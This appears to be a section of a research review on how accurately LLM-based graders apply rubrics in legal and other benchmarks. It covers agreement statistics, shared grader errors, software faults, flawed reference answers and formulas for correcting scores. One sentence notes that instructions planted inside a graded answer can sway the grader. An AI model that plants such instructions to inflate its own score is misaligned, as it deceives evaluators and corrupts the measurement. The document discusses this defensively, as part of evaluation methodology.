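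A cheaper approach is to show the grader two answers side by side but have it score each one, which keeps an absolute scale while giving the grader something to compare against. *MENLO* (2025) tested this on how natural answers sound to native speakers of 47 languages. Compared with scoring one answer at a time, it improved the graders' accuracy at predicting preferences by up to 18%, and the scores also became more accurate. *K-Bench* needs no extra grading. It takes the rubric scores that the same grader gave two models on the same task and counts which model scored higher. This removes the effect of a grader's general strictness, and it separated some neighbouring models that the average scores could not.

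Comparing answers can also produce criteria for a rubric. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini compared pairs of answers during training and wrote new criteria for the differences it found. On both general and expert tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed one trained on fixed human-written rubrics. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the higher scores didn't come from grading on them. But o3-mini made the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether criteria based on experts' preferences would work as well.

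Yang and colleagues plan to use the attorneys' choices to derive rubrics that reproduce their preferences. Those rubrics could make some of the attorneys' unstated standards explicit. They could also turn a preference for long documents into criteria that seem to measure legal quality, so the researchers would need to test them on pairs where the shorter document is better.

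## How accurately do automated graders apply a rubric?

A good rubric still produces wrong scores if the grader misapplies it. Benchmarks use automated graders because paying attorneys to check Harvey's 75,000 criteria again for every new model would be too expensive. To decide how far to trust an automated grader, developers compare its scores with experts' scores on a sample of the same answers.

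### How to validate a grader

The experts should grade without seeing the automated verdicts or each other's. The developer can then compare the experts' verdicts with the automated grader's on each criterion to find how often the grader gives a false pass or a false fail, and compare the totals to see whether the final scores are close.

Checking a grader's accuracy requires looking at both its total scores and its verdicts on individual criteria. If a grader wrongly denies a memo three points for the consent requirement and wrongly awards it three points for another criterion, the total is still right despite two wrong verdicts. A grader can also get most criteria right but consistently produce totals that are too low, if nearly all its errors are false fails.

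Nagl recommends validating a grader on answers that were not used to choose or adjust it. If the grader will be used on new tasks, the test should also include new tasks, because a grader adjusted to one exam question may do worse on another.

### A majority is easier to agree with than a colleague

Developers often judge a grader by whether it agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. For Legal Research Bench, Vals AI had three attorneys and three candidate graders judge the same 341 criteria, drawn from 45 answers to 15 questions. The graders agreed with the majority of the attorneys with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.64. The graders therefore appear to be better than the attorneys.

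But the two figures aren't directly comparable. A majority of three cancels out some individual mistakes, so a competent grader will agree with the majority more often than with any one attorney. If each attorney is right about 91% of the time and their errors are independent, two attorneys will agree on about 83% of criteria, which is the published figure. The majority will be right almost 98% of the time, and a fourth attorney of the same ability would agree with it on 89% of criteria. GPT-5.4, the grader that Vals AI chose, agreed with the majority on 87.4%, so on these assumptions it is slightly less accurate than an attorney.

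(The paper describes its 83.4% figure in two ways. The table presents it as agreement between pairs of attorneys, but the text calls it agreement with the majority. If the text is right, the graders really did better than the average attorney.)

The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this problem by measuring the grader and a human against the same people:

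1. Set aside one expert's grades.
2. For each answer, check whether the grader or that expert comes closer to the remaining experts.
3. Repeat this for every expert. The grader wins against an expert if it does at least as well, after an allowance for its lower cost, and a statistical test supports the result.
4. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

According to Nagl, the automated grader of the Swiss exam benchmark LEXam passed this test against three experts. However, those experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of only 0.49. Passing shows that the grader could stand in for one of the experts, but not that its grades were right. The test is also easier to pass when the experts agree less.

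### How well graders agree with legal experts

In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade German law exams that students had written and people had already graded. The models graded 71 papers in criminal law and 16 in public law on the official scale from 0 to 18. The researchers measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a grade six points off counts 36 times as much as a grade one point off.

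The table compares their results with those for three benchmarks of model-written answers.

| Study | Sample graded by people | Agreement of the automated grader | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, Legal Research Bench | 341 criteria, 45 answers, three attorneys | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority | Kappa 0.64 between attorneys |
| Chen and colleagues, LexRubric | 50 tasks, each answered by six models, three experts | Kappa 0.59 with individual experts | Not reported |
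| Shi and colleagues, PLawBench | At least 10% of 850 questions, three experts | Correlation of 0.72 to 0.86 between scores, depending on the type of task | Correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 between an expert and the experts' mean |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues, GradeLegal | 71 criminal law and 16 public law papers | Weighted kappa up to 0.60 in criminal law and 0.91 in public law | Weighted kappa 0.91 in public law, not reported in criminal law |

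These figures show useful but imperfect agreement, and they can't be used to rank the four graders. For example, LexRubric's 0.59 measures agreement with individual experts, unlike Legal Research Bench's 0.71. On the assumptions above, Legal Research Bench's grader, GPT-5.4, would agree with a single attorney about 82% of the time, or a kappa of roughly 0.6. Most of the difference between the two figures could therefore come from what each grader was compared with.

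The PLawBench results show that a grader can do well on one kind of legal task and badly on another. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.81 for case analysis but 0.47 for client consultations, where the rubric lists the missing facts that the model being graded should ask about. A developer who tested GPT-5.1 only on case analysis would have missed this weakness. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro as their grader, whose correlations were 0.81 and 0.86.

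GradeLegal's 0.91 in public law matches the human figure, but it is the best result from 27 models and several prompts on only 16 papers, so it is probably partly due to luck. Criminal law was harder. The papers were more than four times as long, because students had written them at home over several months. A legal expert wrote the rubric from the instructor's guidance, and it may not have matched the intended weights.

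In medicine, Nagl reports that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on 34 HealthBench criteria fell within the range of the physicians' agreement with each other. These criteria are probably easier to apply than most because physicians had settled on them by consensus. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive language models on HealthBench's consensus criteria and found that they matched the majority verdict in only 70% to 80% of cases.

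An overall agreement rate can also make errors look rarer than they are. In the Legal Research Bench test, GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of all criteria. But the attorneys had marked only about a third of the criteria as unmet, so GPT-5.4 passed roughly one in six of those. It failed about one in ten of the criteria they had marked as met. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa and passed only one in eleven of the unmet criteria, but it failed one in seven of the met ones. Vals AI preferred GPT-5.4 because its errors were more evenly balanced and distorted the benchmark's scores less.

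### Damaged and padded answers

A developer can test a grader without an expert by damaging an answer and checking whether the score falls. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness* with HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general user requests. They took answers that a grader had already scored and reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted others or added irrelevant ones.

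Reversing statements lowered the scores sharply. The slope, which measures how fast the score falls as more sentences change, was about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Padding had much less effect. Often, more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score fell by a quarter.

This result may be due to the rubrics as much as the graders, although the plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* describes it as a weakness of the graders. The test measures the rubric and the grader together. Padding leaves the correct statements in place, so a grader that applies the criteria faithfully should deduct points only if a criterion concerns relevance or length. Similarly, deleting a sentence should lower the score only if a criterion depended on it.

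Adding a criterion about length may not solve the problem. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of answers in 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A program that counts words would check a memo's two-page limit more reliably.

### Cases the rubric doesn't settle

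Some disagreements arise because the rubric gives no rule for the answer being graded. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Each grader received the question, the official grading rules and a reference solution.

People and models largely agreed on ten of the answers. The other five answered a question about company directors' authority, where the right result depends on an exception for third parties who act in good faith. Three of those five answers reached the right result without citing the section that contains the exception. The official rules combine the correctness of the result with the quality of the reasoning, but don't specify whether such an omission makes the reasoning "good" or "unusable". Two examiners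 gave these three answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third examiner gave them 1 or 2.

Of the 26 automated graders, 22 gave the contested answers average scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three had averages between the lenient and strict readings. The remaining one, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.3, but its scores weren't consistently within the strict examiner's range. None of the models reproduced the strict reading, whatever their size, price or maker.

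Agreeing with two of the three examiners isn't necessarily a mistake, but the graders' agreement hides that the rules don't settle the point. Choosing a grader by its agreement with the panel makes this worse, because a model that followed the strict reading would score lower and not be chosen. The finding rests on three answers to one question, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

The change-of-control rubric has a similar gap. It doesn't specify whether a memo meets the criterion if it correctly states that the customer must consent but doesn't name the clause that requires consent. A lawyer should settle the point, whichever way most graders decide, and write the rule into the criterion.

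### Checking the evidence

A memo may cite a real clause for something the clause doesn't say. To detect this, the grader has to compare the claim with the source, which is harder than finding a statement in the memo. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on the work of research agents, which search for sources and write reports. A model inserted one specific fault into a report or the record of the agent's steps and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the fault was present. A grader succeeded on a pair of original and altered versions if it gave the original a higher score.

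The best graders succeeded on 46% of pairs with faulty reasoning, 55% of those with faulty tool use and 48% of those with faulty reports. (Guessing would score below 50%, because a tie counts as a failure, and a grader that overlooks a small fault will often give both versions the same score.) The graders were especially weak at checking evidence. GPT-5.4 noticed 91% of structural faults in tool use, but only 37% of those that concerned whether the agent's work was grounded in its sources. Newer models may well do better, since the study's graders date from early 2026 or before.

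In addition to grading with a rubric, Vals AI runs a separate check that fails any answer citing an invalid web address or a page that isn't the authority claimed. Across the 13 models first tested, 4.3% of answers met every rubric criterion but failed this check. On one published sample question, Kimi K2.6's answer met all 12 criteria without citing any authority.

### Changes between runs and versions

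An automated grader can give different verdicts when it grades the same answer twice. In the comparison with decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch repeated 82 verdicts by GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and 11 changed. A developer can measure this inconsistency by grading a sample of answers several times, and reduce it by taking the majority verdict from several runs.

Updates to the grader's model are a bigger problem for benchmarks that compare results over months. Nagl cites a study in which new versions changed a grader's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The tested models could then appear to improve only because the grader had become more lenient. Nagl therefore recommends recording the grader's exact version and validating it again after every change. If the provider retires the old version, the developer may also have to regrade the old answers.

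A bad criterion can produce the same wrong verdict in every run, so consistency alone doesn't show that the grading is accurate. Instructions inside an answer can also influence the grader, so developers should test for this before use.

### Why agreement among graders isn't accuracy

Expert validation is expensive, so some developers compare automated graders with each other instead. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions with official rubrics from exams for Brazilian judges. Four graders from three companies scored every answer. Their rankings of the models were almost identical, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings.

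No human graded a sample of the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the graders could all reward formal or long-winded answers, or miss the same subtle legal errors. The near-perfect figure is also less impressive than it looks because the models' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10, and almost any competent grader can tell such different models apart. The graders agreed less on how good the answers were. GPT-5.1 gave Gemini 3 Flash's answers an average of 6.1, while Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answers 7.3.

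Pires and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 the rubrics and had it answer the questions. All four graders gave these answers nearly full marks. This shows that the graders can recognise an answer that fits the rubric closely, but not that they can find a legal error in an ordinary one.

In LexRubric, Chen and colleagues found that their grader, Qwen3.6-27B, ordered pairs of models the same way as three other automated graders about 99% of the time, but the same way as experts only 90% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experts graded six fairly strong models while the automated graders ranked all 18, including several very weak ones. Still, the 99% figure can't be used as an estimate of agreement with experts.

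Agreement between graders would be good evidence of accuracy if their mistakes were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch tested for this independence by comparing ordinary language-model graders with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. Because the two kinds work so differently, they might make different mistakes. The test covered 5,003 verdicts on essays, chemistry answers, dialogues and health advice, with human labels for each.

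The automated graders largely made the same mistakes. Seven of the nine samples used graded scales, and on all seven the graders agreed more with each other than with the human labels. On ratings of chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, for instance, their average weighted kappa was 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with the human labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, one of the decision models. Three language-model graders judged each case, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's error. If the graders' errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50% would have done so. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 87% of verdicts repeated the model's error, compared with 48% expected if the errors were independent.

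Not all of these were clear mistakes. Where several people had rated the same answer, most of Jev's confident errors were on answers the raters disagreed about. But the graders also made the same errors as each other where the raters were unanimous, possibly because the raters followed conventions that nobody had written into the criteria. No legal task was included, so the share of errors that graders have in common in legal grading is unknown.

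Shared errors also limit the value of a panel of graders. Rao and Callison-Burch found no case where the median verdict of several graders was reliably better than the best single grader. But Al Zubaer and colleagues combined several open models and raised the weighted kappa by up to 0.15 over the best member. These results are compatible because averaging reduces random errors but can't remove an error that every grader makes. A single model's exam grade can easily be a few points too high or too low by chance, so averaging can improve it.

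### What makes grading more accurate

Giving the grader information about the task often helps most. With neither a rubric nor a sample solution, agreement in GradeLegal was only 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law, compared with 0.60 and 0.91 for the best results with both. According to Nagl, GPT-5 gained more from the rubric than from the solution. But the same additions made GPT-5.1's grades worse, so a prompt that works for one model may not work for its successor. Nagl also cites evidence that, without a reference answer, automated graders agree with experts only on questions the graders could have answered themselves.

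Examples of graded answers can convey conventions that the criteria leave out. In *Autorubric*, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in grading university chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 of 819 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. A small model that other researchers had trained on human verdicts from the same course reached 86.8%. Such training requires hundreds of graded answers, more than most legal tasks have.

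Researchers disagree about whether the grader should see the whole rubric at once. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research institute RAND, compared five methods on four benchmarks that experts had graded. Giving the model a single complete rubric worked best, reducing the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

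*Autorubric* instead sends each criterion to the grader separately. Its developers argue that a good impression on one criterion can otherwise influence the grading of the next. Wang and colleagues found that dividing up the report also helped GPT-5.4, which noticed 55% of the faults when it judged a research report in sections, compared with 38% when it judged the report as a whole.

These studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Dev and colleagues compared total scores. An expert's total may reflect how the parts of an answer fit together, which a sum of separate verdicts can miss. Also, if the grader is slightly too strict on every criterion, those errors add up in the total. Studies that favour yes-or-no items usually measure agreement on each item, where slight strictness has a less visible effect.

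The tasks also differ. Wang and colleagues hid a single fault in a long document, which a grader is more likely to notice if it reads only one section. Reading the whole document still worked better for some faults, such as a report that drifts away from the question. A legal memo can contain both kinds. A grader can find a wrong notice period in a single section, but it has to read the whole memo to check whether the advice is consistent with the memo's interpretation of the consent clause.

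A lawyer can write a rubric of 57 yes-or-no criteria, and the grader can either judge them one at a time or read them all together and return 57 verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran the same language models both ways on identical criteria, their main findings didn't change, but judging criteria one at a time cost up to 1.8 times as much. For a short memo, a detailed rubric that the grader reads as a whole is therefore a sensible starting point. For long reports, a developer should try both methods on a sample that experts have graded.

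A grader's errors are easier to find when it must give evidence for its scores. Nagl proposes having the grader quote the passage that earns each credit and having a program check that the passage exists. This catches invented quotations but not misunderstood ones. For example, a memo may state that consent is unnecessary and then reject that view two sentences later. If the grader quotes only the first statement, the quotation will pass the check even though the memo concludes the opposite.

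A grader can also pass uncertain cases to a second grader. Both decision models were usually less confident when they were wrong, so a developer could send their low-confidence verdicts to a stronger model. But the stronger models repeated many of the same errors, so accuracy rose by at most 1.7 points over the best single grader available. People give better second opinions but cost much more. In a calculus exam that Nagl cites, about 70% of the items had to go to human graders before the combined system was as accurate as people working alone.

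## How far can grading errors distort a measured capability?

False fails and false passes rarely cancel out. They tend to raise weak models' scores and lower strong models' scores, and they can reverse a ranking if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

### From the true pass rate to the observed one

Let p be the share of criteria that a model's answers really satisfy. Let a be the false-fail rate, the share of met criteria that the grader rejects, and b the false-pass rate, the share of unmet criteria that it accepts. Then

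observed pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b).

If a grader wrongly fails 5% of satisfied criteria (a) and wrongly passes 20% of unsatisfied ones (b), a model that satisfies 95% of criteria appears to satisfy 91.25%, and one that satisfies 90% appears to satisfy 87.5%. Both measured scores include b, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, or 0.75. The gap therefore shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, and detecting it takes about two and a half times as many independent criteria as it would with error-free grading.

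*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that grading errors can raise or lower a model's score, depending on its true rate. The observed and true rates are equal at p = b/(a + b), which is 80% in this example. Models below that point look better than they are, and models above it look worse. Even a perfect model would score only 95%, so a benchmark can seem to leave room for improvement when none remains.

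### When the grader treats two models differently

If a and b are the same for every model, the ranking is still right on average. But suppose model A satisfies 95% of criteria and model B 92%, and the grader wrongly fails 8% of A's met criteria and only 2% of B's, perhaps because A discusses consent in unexpected places. With b = 20% for both, the observed rates are

A: 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.884
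B: 0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.918.

A is 3 points better but appears more than 3 points worse. A false-fail rate of just 4.5% for A would have erased its lead. Adding more tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found that grading errors affected models unequally in tests that include images. With the stored answers unchanged, one benchmark's official scoring program added 22 points to one model's score and took 19 from another's because of its rule for answers in an unexpected format. In a check of 60 items, the program wrongly denied Llama credit on 31% and wrongly gave Pixtral credit on 10%.

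Rubric scores can also depend on which model is being graded. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) used tasks whose final results a program can check. Rubric scores still differed between model families after accounting for whether the result was right. The grader may have been biased, or the models may have differed in how well they worked. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), by contrast, switching to a grader from another model family changed the level of the scores but not their order.

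### Why all-pass scores are so fragile

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 1% of met criteria, and its errors are independent. A flawless report on Harvey's change-of-control task, which must meet all 57 criteria to pass, would then pass with a probability of 0.99⁵⁷, or 56%. At a false-fail rate of 2%, that probability falls to 32%. The same errors would lower the expected criterion pass rate for flawless reports by only one or two percentage points.

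False passes raise the measured pass rate, but they mainly help reports that almost succeed. If the false-pass rate b is 20% and there are no false fails, a report that misses one criterion passes 20% of the time, and one that misses three passes 0.8% of the time. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 30 are flawless, 30 miss one criterion and 40 miss three. With 1% false fails and 20% false passes, about 21 reports would pass instead of 30, and roughly one in six of those 21 would have missed a criterion without the grader noticing.

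These results also depend on how the errors are distributed across reports. If a software fault makes the grader reject all 57 criteria in one out of a hundred flawless reports and none in the others, the false-fail rate is still 1%, but 99% of the reports pass. If the same number of errors is spread so that no report has more than one, 57% of reports have an error and only 43% pass.

This makes it hard to infer the best models' true all-pass rate. In Vals AI's test of Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon failed only about two criteria per report, so if even a modest share of those fails were grading errors, many reports that met every criterion could have been marked as falling short.

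Requiring both of two graders to pass a criterion makes false passes rarer and false fails more common. Vals AI used this rule for its criterion pass rates before version 1.1 of its test. It now averages the two graders' rates and notes that the figures are higher as a result.

### Four places where an error can start

A wrong verdict can have causes other than grader error. The table uses invented examples to show four places where an error could make a good change-of-control memo lose points.

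| Source of the error | Example | Would grading the memo again help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A criterion has the wrong sign, so the memo loses points for avoiding a mistake | No |
| Automated grader | It overlooks the consent requirement in a long paragraph | Perhaps, if the error was random |
| Software that feeds the grader | It drops the appendix that lists the consents | No |
| Reference answer | It gives the wrong notice period, so the grader rejects the right one | No |

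### Three failed judgments that earned 85 to 90 points

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) compared an automated grader with a real examination committee. Three models took the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. To pass the written part, candidates must draft a judgment that scores at least 50 of 100 points and contains no fundamental error. The committee graded the models' judgments by its usual standards. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

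Each cell below gives the points for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, in that order.

| Part of the grade (maximum) | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language (10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
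| Total (100) | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

GPT-4.1 beat Bielik by 29 points in the committee's grading and by 3 in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also reversed the committee's order of the top two. The two sets of grades were closest on language and furthest apart on the law. The committee found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist and that GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem absent from the case, yet GPT-4o gave all three judgments 28 of 30 points for their use of legal provisions.

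The rubric probably contributed to this, because its criterion on provisions was a broad check that the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable laws, and it didn't list them. A separate criterion for each required provision would have been easier to apply. The study shows that automated grading can fail badly, but it covers only three judgments and a grader from 2024, so it can't establish how often current graders fail like this.

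### Work that never reached the grader

Lawyers usually propose edits to a contract as tracked changes, which show the other side what they have added and deleted. Vals AI found that the software for Harvey's benchmark dropped these marks when it read the agents' Word files, so the graders couldn't see insertions and deletions, although some criteria depended on them. Vals AI corrected the fault, and Harvey's code now includes the fix.

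Nobody has published scores from before and after this repair, so its effect is unknown. Version 1.1 of Vals AI's test fixed similar problems by letting graders see comments in Word files and giving them reports that agents had saved to certain folders. Comparing scores with the previous version wouldn't isolate the effect of these fixes, because Vals AI also updated the tasks and reran every model.

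Some rules about files are deliberate. Artificial Analysis accepts a report only under the exact filename that the task specifies, while Harvey's software tolerates small deviations. A perfect report with a slightly wrong filename therefore fails Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark but can pass Harvey's.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect of a similar fault. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested nine models on airline customer service, once with general-purpose agent software and once with software written for this benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involved the booking database, the general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than the specialised one. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without triggering that ending. The grader had run on 98% of the specialised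 agent's conversations and 51% of the general-purpose agent's, and the leaderboard had recorded the rest as failures.

Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the saved records of the ungraded conversations. The general-purpose agent's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because they only require it to leave the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change to the database, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The corrected comparison is fair because the same rule applies to both agents, but the 43% overstates how often the general-purpose agent did useful work.

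Regrading can introduce errors of its own. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, a program for regrading old results failed to recognise one agent's name. It then reconstructed the conversations without the tools that the simulated customer had used. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed them. A correct and announced repair to the benchmark's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

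### Faulty questions and reference answers

The largest published corrections come from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, most of them at Yale, review six benchmarks and find the cause of 308 apparent model errors. They attributed 194 to a flawed question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. The next table gives average accuracy over four attempts on three of the benchmarks, before and after correction.

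| Benchmark | Number of questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |

Most of the errors on PHYBench came from the grader, a program that compares the form of two formulas. It gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was the same quantity written as √6·P/18. Correcting the errors moved GPT-5.6-Sol from last place to first. The new ranking means little because the three scores are within 3 points of each other and each has a standard error of about 3 points. It is clearer that Gemini's original 20-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol wasn't real.

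The HLE-Physics result is weaker evidence than it looks because the physicists, to save time, reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in an earlier run. They excluded 86 of these questions as flawed. If the model scored nothing on those 86 in the main test, dropping them would by itself raise its score from 47% to 82%, which is more than the published increase. The exclusions may well be justified, but nobody looked for equally flawed questions on which the grader had accepted the model's answer.

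CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, avoids this problem. Experts reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29 and excluded one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6-Sol still gained 26 points.

According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), Balepur and colleagues found that removing badly written multiple-choice questions changed model rankings more than removing questions at random did. The flaws weren't necessarily the cause, however, because the remaining questions may have differed in difficulty or content.

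### How much do rubric repairs change?

Rubric repairs have had smaller measured effects. Splitting bundled criteria didn't change the ranking of models in Dixit and Hosseini's experiments. On LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark they used, splitting one type of bundle at a time moved average scores by less than a point.

Changing what the criteria require can affect scores more. τ²-bench's maintainers revised the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 old conversations with the revised criteria, 77 results changed, some to pass and some to fail. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

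Before the release of *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, experts graded a sample of answers to find faults in its grading criteria. One criterion was then restored, five were reworded, and the sign was corrected on thirteen that describe mistakes. A wrong sign is especially harmful because even a perfect grader would return the wrong result every time.

### Correcting a score with measured error rates

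If a developer knows a and b, the first formula can be solved for the true pass rate:

p = (observed − b) / (1 − a − b).

In the first example, this turns 91.25% back into 95%. The developer must estimate both rates from an expert-graded sample. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both this sample and the test itself. The interval can be wide. Even with unlimited automated verdicts, estimating the 95% to within one point either way would require expert verdicts on about 2,900 met criteria.

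The experts' time may be better spent grading a random sample of the model's answers and reporting that pass rate directly, especially if the model is strong. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a grader must be for its corrected score to be more precise than this direct estimate, given the same number of expert verdicts. If a and b are equal, both must be below about 15% for a model with a true pass rate of 50%, but below about 4% for a model at 95%. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

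The correction also assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. On biology questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma 3 appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this apparent deficit to 33 points.

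This happened because 1 − a − b was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing a misleading gap of 12.7 points by 0.38 widens it to 33 points. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Another method, PPI++, starts from the pass rate in the expert-graded sample and uses the automated verdicts only to refine it. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

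Fiedler recommends estimating 1 − a − b separately for each model and publishing it with a confidence interval. If this value is low, or differs clearly between models, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most convenient result.

Attorneys often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, so a score corrected for grading errors estimates what a particular group of experts would have decided. For an all-pass score, the developer has to measure errors on whole reports, because calculating them from the error rate per criterion would assume that the errors are independent.

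### What repeated runs and expert review can repair

Repeated grading reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of met criteria, at random and independently each time. Only about 5% of flawless reports graded on 57 criteria would pass all of them. If the grader runs three times and the majority decides, the false-fail rate drops to 0.7% and 66% of these reports pass. But if four of the five percentage points come from criteria that the grader misreads every time, the majority vote reduces only the remaining point, and about 10% pass.

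To find out which kind of error is largest, Nagl suggests grading a sample of answers several times, with different versions of the rubric and with two graders. The developer can then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between grading runs, rubric versions and graders, and how much comes from the answers.

Requiring the grader to quote the answer, and having a program check that the quotations appear there, protects against some false passes. It does little about false fails, because a grader that overlooks a passage has nothing to quote. If a quotation isn't in the answer, Nagl would have the grader try again or send the answer to an examiner, but never deduct points, since the mistake is the grader's. The program should also search the original file, because faulty extracted text would hide problems like the lost tracked changes.

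Expert review can correct any of the four sources of error, but the result depends on which cases experts review. Take 1,000 criteria of which a model truly meets 900, with a = 5% and b = 20% again. The grader makes 45 false fails and 20 false passes, so the observed rate is 87.5%, below the true 90%. If experts review only the failed criteria, they correct the 45 false fails but leave the 20 false passes, and the score rises to 92%, above the true rate. Reviewing only the verdicts on which graders disagree similarly misses the errors they share. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of undisputed passes and fails.

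The experts' grades may need correcting too. Nagl reports that a review of the largest grading differences between GPT-5 and professors on US law exams found mistakes by both.

Models can't yet reliably repair flawed questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* reports that three models reduced the share of questions with at least two detected flaws from 97% to between 64% and 68%. But an automated checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions.

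### Nagl's seven safeguards

In October 2026, Nagl combined many of these repairs in a design for grading law exams, the "trustworthy rubric judge".

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric that credits arguments, with separate paths for defensible alternatives | Penalties for good answers that differ from the reference | The expert may not foresee every path |
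| Quotations that a program checks | Credit for text that isn't in the answer | The grader may misunderstand a real passage |
| Trial answers with known results | Rewards for padding, copied facts or invented authorities | The trials cover only known problems |
| Repeated runs, with the sources of variation separated | Grades that depend on chance | Every run may contain the same error |
| Comparison with blind human grades | Consistent strictness or leniency | The people may disagree, and a model update requires a new comparison |
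| Referral of doubtful cases to an examiner, who makes the final decision | Unchecked automated grades | The examiner may accept a wrong grade that looks convincing |
| A log of rubric versions, model versions, prompts and changes | Errors that nobody can trace | The log doesn't correct anything by itself |

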